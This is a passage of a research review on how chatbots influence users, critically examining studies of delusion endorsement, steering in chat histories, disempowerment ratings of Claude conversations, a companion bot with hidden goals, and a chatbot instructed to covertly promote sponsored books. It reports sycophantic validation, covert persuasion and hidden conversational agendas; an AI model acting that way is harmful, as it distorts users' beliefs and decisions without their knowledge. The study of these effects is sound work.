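DelusionEval, in which Moore and colleagues replayed transcripts from 18 of these users to newer models, gives better evidence that chatbots don't have to echo their users. In excerpts selected because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, GPT-4o endorsed one in 36.7% of its new replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. The rate in the original replies was 85.4%, but that is partly due to how the excerpts were selected. Comparing the two reruns is fairer and suggests that the strong user-to-chatbot pathway in the logs reflects the models these people used, mostly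 GPT-4o where the model is known.

Nobody knows how the users would have reacted to GPT-5.4's replies. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails to change it, so a chatbot that objected might have left the belief intact, or the user might have switched to a more agreeable chatbot. The effect of the original chatbots therefore depends on what they are compared with, which could be a sceptical chatbot, an evasive one or none at all.

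An experiment could settle this for a specific alternative, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour for this purpose. A trial of a safer model would raise fewer objections. A company that had built a model less prone to endorsing delusions could release it first to a random half of its users and compare the two groups, especially their first messages in each new conversation. The company would briefly withhold the safer model from the other half, as it does in any gradual release.

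## Chat records of ordinary users

People who contact a support group or a journalist about a chatbot are not typical users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary use by paying 300 people to donate their ChatGPT histories. The donors requested their conversations from OpenAI, which European law entitles people to do.

The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the histories leave out people who tried ChatGPT and gave it up. But the donors wrote their messages for their own purposes, before any researcher asked to see them.

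### Suggestions followed and declined

Karnam and colleagues studied who steers these conversations. They counted a ChatGPT reply as an attempt to steer if it ended with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information. They then used GPT-4o to classify, from each reply and the user's next message, whether the user had accepted the proposal or supplied the information. It labelled 18.3% of turns as suggestions followed and 24.6% as suggestions declined. In the other 57.1%, ChatGPT had made no suggestion.

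Users therefore followed 18.3 / (18.3 + 24.6), or about 43%, of the suggestions. This is probably too high, because the method can't label suggestions in the final reply of a conversation, which the user never answers. If final replies contain suggestions as often as other replies do, counting those suggestions as declined would lower the rate to about 36% in a conversation of six turns, the average length in these histories.

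The label also covers very different events. If a user asks which laptop to buy and then answers ChatGPT's question about their budget, the turn counts as a suggestion followed, though the user still wants a laptop and is still directing the search. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and then accepts ChatGPT's offer of a meal plan for the week, the new subject came from the model. This is closer to steering, although it may not change what the user believes or wants.

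This ambiguity affects the comparison between kinds of conversation. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. They declined every suggestion in 55.6% of the adviser conversations. Karnam and colleagues infer that people are more likely to follow the model's lead in personal or emotional conversations. However, role-play made up 43.3% of the companion conversations. When a model ends each scene with "What do you do next?", the user will answer nearly every time, because the game requires it.

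GPT-4o's labels for steering were right in 75% of the 262 turns that people checked. Two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 83.4%, which means they agreed on about 90% of turns if they used the three labels in roughly the published proportions. GPT-4o was therefore clearly less reliable than a person. The researchers suggest that humans found the task almost as hard, but they base this on the kappa, which excludes the agreement expected by chance, while the 75% includes it. GPT-4o's 25% error rate is also larger than the share of turns it labelled as suggestions followed.

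### Why followed suggestions became more common

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards, the share rose to almost 50%. It could have risen because ChatGPT made more suggestions, because users became more willing to follow them, or because conversations grew longer.

An increase of this size could occur just because ChatGPT makes more suggestions, even if users always follow 43% of them. If ChatGPT makes a suggestion in 10% of turns, users follow one in 4.3% of turns. If it makes a suggestion in 43% of turns, users follow one in 18.5% of turns, more than four times as often. Turns with a suggestion did become more common after GPT-4o's release, so this explains at least part of the rise. Calculating the acceptance rate for each month would show whether users had also changed.

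Longer conversations also give users more chances to follow a suggestion. If the chance in each turn is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* turns is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

For this to rise from 11% to 50% with *p* unchanged, conversations would have to become about six times as long. Karnam and colleagues report that conversations with steering got longer, and suggest that successful steering encourages longer exchanges. Longer conversations could also lead to more steering, since they have more room for suggestions. Accepting a suggestion with a reply such as "yes, please" also adds a turn to the conversation.

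A fourth possibility is that the mix of users changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024 and compared them with daily samples of all users' conversations. Individuals barely changed their habits. For example, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the kinds of task they brought shifted only a little. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

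The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study also started using ChatGPT at different times, so the averages for 2025 include people who weren't in the averages for 2023. Comparing each donor with their own earlier conversations would remove this effect.

From mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages in the histories with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to about 60%. Users treated ChatGPT as human-like in 20% to 30% of their turns throughout. The rise is therefore more likely to come from changes to the model than from users prompting it, and users did not respond by treating ChatGPT as more human-like. But the measure for users is crude, because addressing ChatGPT as "you" was enough to count.

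Users disclosed personal information in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like language, compared with 20% when it didn't. This difference doesn't show that the language encouraged disclosure, because a conversation about a bereavement, for example, would lead both the model to express more sympathy and the user to share more personal details.

### Users settle into habits

Users' messages can also become more uniform without becoming more like the model's. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people, looking only at the first message of each session, before the model had replied. The sessions came from WildChat, the public collection that Qiu and colleagues used to test for a loss of diversity.

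The researchers separated what a user requested from how the user worded the request. In "Please write a poem about autumn", the request is the poem and the wording is "Please". For each part, they measured the distance in meaning between sessions, where 0 means identical text. Among 2,032 longer-term users, both requests and wording became steadily more similar to those in the user's previous few sessions.

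Zhu and colleagues tested whether later sessions looked more uniform only because more repetitive people stay for more sessions. They shuffled the order of each user's sessions, keeping the same people and messages, and repeated the analysis 50 times. The decline almost disappeared, so it reflects change within users' histories.

Wording settled much faster than requests. The researchers counted how many distinct types of each a user had tried by session *i*, and the averages closely fitted these curves:

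*types of request ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898*

*types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450*

By the fifth session, the curves show about four types of request and two types of wording. By the twentieth, they show about 14 types of request but only three or four types of wording.

Users' wording did not become more alike. The average distance between two users' wording stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's neighbouring sessions was between 0.08 and 0.11. This is evidence against ChatGPT having a strong common influence on wording, which should have made users' prompts more alike. The analysis provides little evidence about opinions, because a person can ask for help in the same words for a year while changing their mind about what to ask for.

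Users tended to keep their early wording. The word "please" appeared in 29% of later opening messages from people who had used it in their first five sessions, but in 2.5% of those from people who hadn't. For the 13 expressions tested, the ratio between the two rates ranged from about 6 to 49, compared with about 2 for an arbitrary letter. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as early experience shaping later habits.

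Some people say "please" to everyone. The researchers tried to account for this by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. But whether someone used a word early is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't distinguish a habit formed in the first five sessions from one the person already had. The researchers acknowledge that the data cannot establish causes.

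Zhu and colleagues also examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available on the site. These users' wording differed more between their last few GPT-3.5 sessions and their first few GPT-4 sessions than it did among those last GPT-3.5 sessions. They conclude that a new model can prompt users to start exploring again, which would mean that the change of model affected how people wrote.

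The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, though, because sessions on opposite sides of the switch are also further apart in time. The same gap might appear between the earlier and later sessions of someone who never switched. People also chose when to try GPT-4, and may have done so because they were bored with their old routine. Users who stayed with GPT-3.5 over the same period would be a better comparison.

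Habits also complicate the tests based on message order, because the model's measured influence could fall over time simply as users became more predictable.

### Rating conversations for the risk to users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to look for harm. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for three forms of disempowerment potential, each on a scale from none to severe.

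Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe case would be Claude confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users leave moral judgements to Claude, and is severe when they do so systematically. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as whether to leave a partner and what to write to them. The table gives approximate rates per conversation from Anthropic's summary of the study.

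| Form of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common form at the first two levels and the least common at the severe level. This may be because a severe rating, by definition, requires the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, which few people would do within a single conversation. Someone who asks about their marriage, job and savings in three separate conversations could produce three moderate ratings and no severe one.

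Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 exchanges, adding emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every case except the severe ones. The first filter also removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a related risk factor. Because a Claude model judged other Claude models' conversations, it may have missed some of the same problems they did.

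### Who starts it

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe.

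This doesn't show that the factors cause the potential. The same model rated both from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation could raise all the model's ratings. Users may also hand over more decisions because they are dependent, or become dependent by handing them over.

Users generally asked for the answers Claude gave, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom objected to them. In conversations with at least moderate reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, while outright invention was rare. Users then built on Claude's confirmation, and most of these conversations escalated. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude going along, rather than being passively manipulated.

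Who made the request is only part of the question of influence. The answer can still influence the user who asked for it, as in the formal models of sycophancy. Earlier answers may also have led the user to ask. Someone who has received a confident verdict every evening for six months might begin to ask for one, and a transcript of only the last evening would show the willing request but not the months that led to it.

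### Why potential is not change

A single transcript contains no measure of what the user believed before the conversation, and usually none of what they did afterwards. If Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the user may have held that belief for ten years or formed it that night, and the conversation could receive the same rating either way. The rating describes the risk in the exchange, not whether harm followed.

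The researchers also looked for signs of what they call actualised disempowerment, meaning that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), they found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude. Most people who had adopted a false belief showed no regret.

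Even these cases lack a comparison. A user who sent their sister a hostile message with Claude's help might have sent a worse one without it.

The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Suppose each user has five conversations a week, or 260 a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, users would average 0.2 conversations a year with severe reality distortion potential. If these conversations were spread at random, about 18% of users would have at least one in a year. If they were instead concentrated among users who had no other kind, less than 0.1% of users would be affected, but in every conversation they had. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using single transcripts.

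### The rise over time and users' approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend the researchers instead rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10% of these conversations.

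The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it developed over several months, whereas a change in the model's behaviour should have had much of its effect at once. Conversations about riskier subjects also became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

The people giving feedback may also have changed, or become more comfortable discussing their problems. As models improve, users also have fewer failures to complain about. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 2.9%, though the number is still 20. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Hicke and Tomlinson's results are another reason for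 caution, because a population can change a lot even when the people in it hardly do.

For all three forms, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. When there were signs that people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, approval fell below average. This drop is partly built into the measure, because expressions of regret counted as signs. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average.

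Users never saw an alternative to the risky reply, so a high rating doesn't mean they preferred it to a better one. Someone who gets help with a painful break-up may be grateful for the attention and would perhaps have rated a more careful answer just as highly. The rating also applied to the whole conversation, so it can't show which reply pleased the user. Still, if the risk had been obvious and unpleasant to users, their ratings should have been lower.

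Higher approval matters most if companies train models on it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. Increasing the size of the sets didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies it picked. This preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. It didn't reward disempowerment the way users' ratings seemed to, but it didn't reliably protect against it either.

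### How much control people keep over a task

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a study of 249,834 Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The study used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels: the AI works alone, the AI needs minimal human input, the two are equal partners, the human leads with the AI's help, and the AI needs continuous human involvement.

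The human led with Claude's help in 72% of conversations, and the first two levels accounted for 18.2%. Claude worked largely alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. People took more care with high-stakes tasks. They used Claude's output unchanged in 13% of these tasks, compared with 21% of trivial ones, and their conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks.

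The scale measures something narrower than control, because its classifier was told to count a conversation as human-led when the "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task." A person seeking medical advice has to describe their symptoms, so the conversation will tend to count as human-led even if that person accepts everything Claude concludes. Health can therefore rate as human-led and still be among the subjects with the highest disempowerment potential, as *Who's in Charge?* found. Unlike Ru's distinction between carrying out a step and governing the activity, the Human Agency Scale, as applied here, does not separate supplying information from making the judgement.

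The measured direction of influence can depend on the definition used. When ChatGPT asks a user shopping for a laptop for a budget and the user answers £600, the user is being steered under Karnam and colleagues' labels. On the Human Agency Scale, the same answer is human input and counts toward rating the human as in the lead.

Shao and colleagues could not read the Claude conversations, so they tested each of their classifiers on ten conversations from WildChat. The classifiers initially agreed with the researchers 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the instructions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. Because the instructions were revised to fit the test conversations, the 100% figure gives little indication of how accurate the classifiers were on the other quarter of a million conversations.

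### Donated histories and company samples

The way that researchers obtain conversations determines which questions they can answer.

| Records | Size | Follow the same person? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated ChatGPT histories (Karnam and colleagues) | 300 people | Yes, for up to three years | Paid volunteers who use ChatGPT regularly |
| Public WildChat records (Zhu and colleagues) | 7,955 users | Yes, but identified by internet address | Users knew that others would see their chats |
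| Copilot records held by Microsoft (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 11,905 users | Yes, for up to six months | Outsiders cannot check the conversations |
| Claude records held by Anthropic (*Who's in Charge?*) | 1.5 million conversations | No | One conversation at a time |

A company can draw a random sample of everyone who uses its product, so its records are the best source for estimating how common a pattern is. A pattern that affected one user in 1,300 would probably not appear in chats donated by 300 people. Volunteers may also differ from people who would never let a researcher read their chats, and people with a lot to hide are especially unlikely to donate.

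Donated histories are better for studying change because they show what the same person wrote in 2023 and in 2025. Researchers can also question the donors. Karnam and colleagues asked theirs how they used ChatGPT, and other researchers could ask about beliefs or about what donors did after a conversation. The Copilot study shows that companies could follow individuals too. The analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations doesn't show how individuals changed, because the researchers examined each transcript separately to protect privacy. Anthropic suggests that studying users over time would help.

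Anyone can repeat an analysis of public records, but WildChat users are unusual. About 95% had only one conversation, and only 837 of more than 2.6 million met the requirements Karnam and colleagues set for people donating their chat histories. Even a sample of those heavy users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents highly proficient users and that an IP address is a poor way to identify a person.

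Collections of chat records differ in more than topic and length. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. They then matched pairs of collections on subject, purpose, length and the way users followed up. Classifiers could still tell each pair apart 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A pattern found in one collection may therefore result from how its conversations were gathered, and the simplest check is to repeat the analysis on another collection.

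Changes to the model can provide something close to a randomised comparison, which none of these records includes. When a company updates its assistant, every user meets the new version at about the same time, on a date none of them chose. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is especially useful because OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers could compare the same donors' messages before, during and after it. If users wrote with more certainty during those days and with less afterwards, the model would be the likely cause. The 300 donors averaged only about 200 conversations a day between them, so researchers could probably detect only a large effect in their histories, though OpenAI has enough conversations to detect a small one.

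## What users notice and report

Chat records seldom show whether users felt led by an assistant or whether they approve of how they changed, so researchers have to ask them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults about a month with a chatbot companion called Day, which had hidden goals for each conversation. They then interviewed the participants and revealed the goals only near the end.

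### A companion with hidden goals

The participants, recruited through personal referrals, were 24 years old on average and exchanged about 168 messages each with Day over roughly nine sessions. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the participant's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and goals for the next conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages, using these notes and one of two strategies. The "vertical" strategy was to stay on a subject and keep probing, even when the user tried to avoid it. The "horizontal" strategy was to follow the user's cues, get "bored" and change the subject often. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

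In the interview, participants first went through their own transcripts and pointed out whatever struck them. They then read excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's profile of them, its memories, its notes on how to talk to them and its goals.

Yun and colleagues sorted the participants' accounts by who was acting (the person, Day or both together) and by four kinds of action: setting goals, carrying them out, adapting, and setting limits. Participants said that both they and Day did all four. Twelve acted on Day's suggestions, such as visiting a bookstore, and one started using exclamation marks because Day did. But participants also changed the subject, turned Day's questions back on it and ended sessions that bored them. One said that Day controlled the flow of the conversation because it never stopped asking questions, while she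 could decide when to start and stop.

Half of the participants (11) said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Day always had hidden goals, so the other half either missed them or didn't mention them. Those who suspected an agenda may not have detected the hidden goals. A chatbot that simply asked a lot of questions might have aroused the same suspicion, and the study had no version of Day without hidden goals for comparison.

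### What disclosure changed

Yun and colleagues report that learning about the goals changed how all 22 participants saw Day's intentions. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation." But the change can't have been large for everyone, since another said the goals didn't matter because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. The interviewers also asked how knowing the strategy had changed participants' view of past conversations, which assumes that it had.

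The disclosure most clearly affected how participants saw Day's apparent adaptation. Most (16) had described Day as adjusting to them, and afterward 11 looked back at such moments more critically. One had believed that Day had learned not to ask deeper questions, but under the horizontal strategy, Day avoided such questions with everyone.

Even so, 16 participants credited Day with adapting. They were at least partly right, because Gemini rewrote the profile and goals from each person's messages. Telling users that a bot had a fixed strategy may therefore lead them to underestimate their own influence on it. The transcripts could settle some of these cases by showing whether Day stopped probing before or after the user objected.

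These accounts concern control over the conversation. The study did not measure whether a month with Day changed anyone's opinions.

### Feeling more capable

Many people feel that using AI gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. In each city, the researchers also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, who could contradict their account. The researchers later interviewed 12 participants again.

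Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself. Participants described feeling greater agency more often than any other experience. They felt better able to complete tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions, deal with other people and, less often, navigate institutions. One parent in Singapore, who had known nothing about autism services, used AI to learn enough to judge their son's clinicians and no longer felt out of control.

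Such reports are themselves evidence, since people may knowingly use AI to do what they want. An office worker in Singapore used AI to finish her work sooner so that she could take two-hour lunches with colleagues. An American felt the urge to ask a chatbot for a simple sum but made himself do it in his head because he was afraid of "getting dumb." In Ru's terms, both still governed the activity, even when AI carried out some of the steps.

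People can feel more capable while becoming more dependent. Participants with unstable lives had the largest gains, and they also used AI for more sensitive matters. One woman had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister," and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. From her account, we can't tell whether she took charge of her life with the chatbot's help or came to rely on it for her most important decisions.

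The feeling of agency can also come from validation. An early-career musician said that AI reminded her of her good qualities and gave people the reassurance they needed. A sycophantic model would reassure anyone, even if their plans were unsound. Mistakes did little to weaken the feeling. A business owner kept using a chatbot that had failed to deliver a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, because she felt it had helped her fulfil more of her potential.

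Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. They don't report how many of the 51 participants felt more capable. People who felt worse off may also have stopped using AI daily, which would have kept them out of the study. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

### Comparing a companion with a new bot

Repeated surveys can reveal changes that users don't notice themselves. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 303 US users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. Users who saw more agency in their companion, meaning an apparent ability to think, plan and act, tended to feel a stronger bond with it and to engage with it and depend on it more. A single survey can't show which of these came first.

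In a second study, 110 of these users talked once a week to a generic GPT-4.1 bot that could draw on their earlier sessions. After each conversation, they rated the bot on the 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The table shows how much higher they had rated their own companion on six of these measures, most of which used seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
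|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot's apparent agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| User's engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of personal disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bot's apparent capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The gap between the new bot and people's own companions widened significantly in the second week on 16 of the 22 measures, then generally narrowed. By the fourth week, the two no longer differed significantly in apparent agency, engagement or attachment. People still felt a more intense relationship with their own companions, confided in them more deeply and saw them as more capable of feeling.

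Hwang and colleagues describe this as convergence, but most of the change only reversed the second week's drop. The two bots differed significantly on eight measures in the first week and on nine in the fourth. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and the less engaged had been more likely to leave, which may also have narrowed the gap. The researchers fitted curves to the ratings and predicted that most of the gaps would close after two to four more conversations. But by the tenth week, the curve for attachment would put the new bot more than six points ahead of people's own companions, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.

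People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new bot highly from the first week. They may have carried expectations over from one bot to the other, or they may give high ratings to everything. A rating therefore partly reflects the person who gives it. Comparing each person's ratings over time reduces this problem. It can also reveal changes that people don't notice themselves, such as a rise in attachment from 3 to 5. But participants rated their own companions only once, so the study can't show whether those relationships changed during the month.

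### Influence that people miss

Asking people whether a system influenced them is a less reliable measure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, but only 22.3% of this group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, and only 14.6% noticed.

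Influence may be especially hard to notice when people write with AI. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes toward the AI's position. According to Scientific American, the writers tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views, and warning them before or afterwards didn't help. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers rework the AI's suggestions to fit their tone and experiences, so the AI's framing becomes part of their own reasoning.

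People may also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products before and after reading an AI summary, and before and after reading customer reviews, which measured each source's effect separately. Participants preferred the reviews and often underestimated the summaries' influence. However, they ranked the sources by helpfulness, and a person can know that a summary swayed them without finding it helpful.

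Self-reports are sometimes accurate. Users in the debate experiment noticed the convergence but underestimated it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose AI personalised its advice using context moved closer to its rankings and correctly reported feeling more influenced. Yet they rated the AI no better or worse than other participants did, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect.

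### Whether people endorse the change

People may welcome a change they didn't notice. One way to find out is to explain to them how it came about and ask whether they endorse it. This respects their right to change their minds, and the answer can't be found in a transcript.

This test can fail because the change may also have altered the standard by which the person judges it. If a system turned Bob, from the earlier example, into a conspiracy theorist, he would probably be glad it did. His endorsement would be sincere, but it would come from the preferences whose origin is in question.

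In a less extreme case, a participant in Beacock and colleagues' study said she kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT because she believed that whatever it produced was much better than her own writing. If she judges her emails by how closely they resemble ChatGPT's, she will approve of every change that makes them more similar. She had doubted herself long before she used AI, so ChatGPT may not have created this standard, but her approval would still be weak evidence that her writing had improved. Users give above-average approval to Claude conversations that could distort their judgement, and this is hard to interpret for the same reason.

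### Asking later and disclosing in stages

Asking users later helps because the pleasure of a conversation fades and its consequences have time to appear. Someone who felt sure about quitting a job may think differently after a month without pay. A break from the assistant also removes its daily reassurance. But people forget what they used to think, so researchers should record at the start what participants believe and which changes they would welcome or regret. Showing participants those answers later can reveal whether they now judge such changes differently. If they do, they can explain why, and others can judge whether the reason is good.

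Staged disclosure separates what users notice on their own from what they endorse after being told. If researchers begin by revealing a bot's strategy, they can't tell whether the user had already noticed it. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem by first asking participants for their own accounts. Two comparison groups would strengthen the method. One would talk to a bot without hidden goals, to show how often people suspect an agenda that isn't there. The other would answer the same questions twice with no disclosure in between, to show how much accounts change just because an interviewer asks again.

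Researchers can also disclose results to users. In case C, they could tell the user that similar people ended at an average of 3 with the model and 5 without it, then ask whether the user is content with a score of 3. Those averages would have to come from a randomised trial.

A choice with real consequences is better evidence of endorsement than an answer in an interview. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their e-book or exchange it for $1, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices.

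That average includes people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had little to reconsider. In the group where 61.2% chose a sponsored book, about 21% of participants would have kept one if people kept both kinds equally often. If only these people changed their minds, a fall of 5 points means about a quarter of them did. People could also exchange their book only for a dollar, so someone who wished they had chosen a different book might still have kept the promoted one. A better test would let people choose again from the whole catalogue.

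## Signals that control has passed to the model

A reversal of control has three parts: the model has more influence than the user, this lasts, and the user didn't knowingly choose it. No transcript can show all three, so anyone looking for a reversal has to rely on indirect signals. The table lists six candidates.

| Signal | What it can detect | Who could observe it | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
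| The user's assistant answers less and less like a fresh copy of the model | The user's influence on the model | User, company or researcher | Useful personalisation |
| The user's views drift when someone asks away from the assistant | A change in the user | Researcher, or a user who keeps a diary | News, other people, learning |
| The user rejects fewer suggestions | Growing deference | Company | Better suggestions |
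| The user copies scripts word for word and asks permission | Decisions handed to the model | Company, in part | Role-play, routine paperwork |
| The user regrets what they first approved | Actions at odds with the user's values | User | A good decision that turned out badly |
| The user's mood, decisions or views change during a break | Dependence, or views that the assistant was sustaining | User or researcher | Missing a useful tool |

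### The assistant's answers and the user's views

The gap between the answers of the user's assistant and those of a fresh copy measures how far the user has influenced the model, so it is not evidence of a reversal by itself. It is still a warning sign, because an assistant that has adapted to a user can then keep the user's opinions from changing, as in case A. The gap could also be close to zero after a complete reversal, because a user who has adopted all of the model's usual opinions gives it nothing to adapt to.

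Views expressed away from the assistant are more direct evidence. In the moral-judgement trial by Lyu and colleagues, people still leaned toward their chatbot's style of reasoning when they judged dilemmas alone two weeks later. But the trial found this by comparing randomly assigned groups. A single user has no comparison group, and a company that sees only chats can't observe what the user says elsewhere.

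### Accepting, copying and asking permission

A company can easily count rejected suggestions, but a falling count could reflect influence in either direction. Suppose a user turns down six of an assistant's first ten restaurant suggestions and only one of the next ten. The user may have become more deferential, or the assistant may have learned that the user is vegetarian, in which case the user has influenced the model.

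Copied scripts are a clearer sign that the user has handed over some control. *Who's in Charge?* examined 13,172 Claude conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential and found that complete scripting was the most common mechanism. Users typically accepted a message Claude had written with a reply such as "perfect" and came back for the next one. The transcripts don't show whether users edited the messages before sending them.

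Some heavily dependent users asked Claude for guidance on decisions like whether to shower or eat first. Some also kept returning after saying they intended to act independently. Returning in this way is better evidence of lost control than the number of requests, because it conflicts with what the user said they wanted.

Requests for permission produce some false positives. The researchers' classifier was looking for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. In the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in the resulting groups, users instead made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Other flagged conversations were role-play, or contained code with the comment "Problem solved, my master". The researchers also stress that deference is not necessarily disempowering, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them.

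### Regret and breaks

Regret is a useful signal because it reflects the user's own standard. But it misses people who still believe the model's claims, such as the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them. It also produces false alarms when someone regrets a carefully considered message only because the recipient reacted badly. A follow-up survey could separate these cases by asking users whether the decision had felt like their own and whether they were happy with the result.

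A break from the assistant could show whether it was sustaining a user's view. If the user's opinion returns to its earlier position after two weeks without the assistant, the assistant was probably sustaining it. If it doesn't, the user may have learned something or the influence may have lasted. Distress during the break is also ambiguous. People who lose their satellite navigation may get lost and annoyed, but they still know where they want to go. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

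There is little evidence on how people respond to breaks from AI. Kirk and colleagues measured how sad people felt about their conversations finishing, but not how they coped without the AI. A direct test would randomly assign half of a group of regular users to stop using the AI for two weeks and ask both halves the same questions.

### Decisions before and after advice

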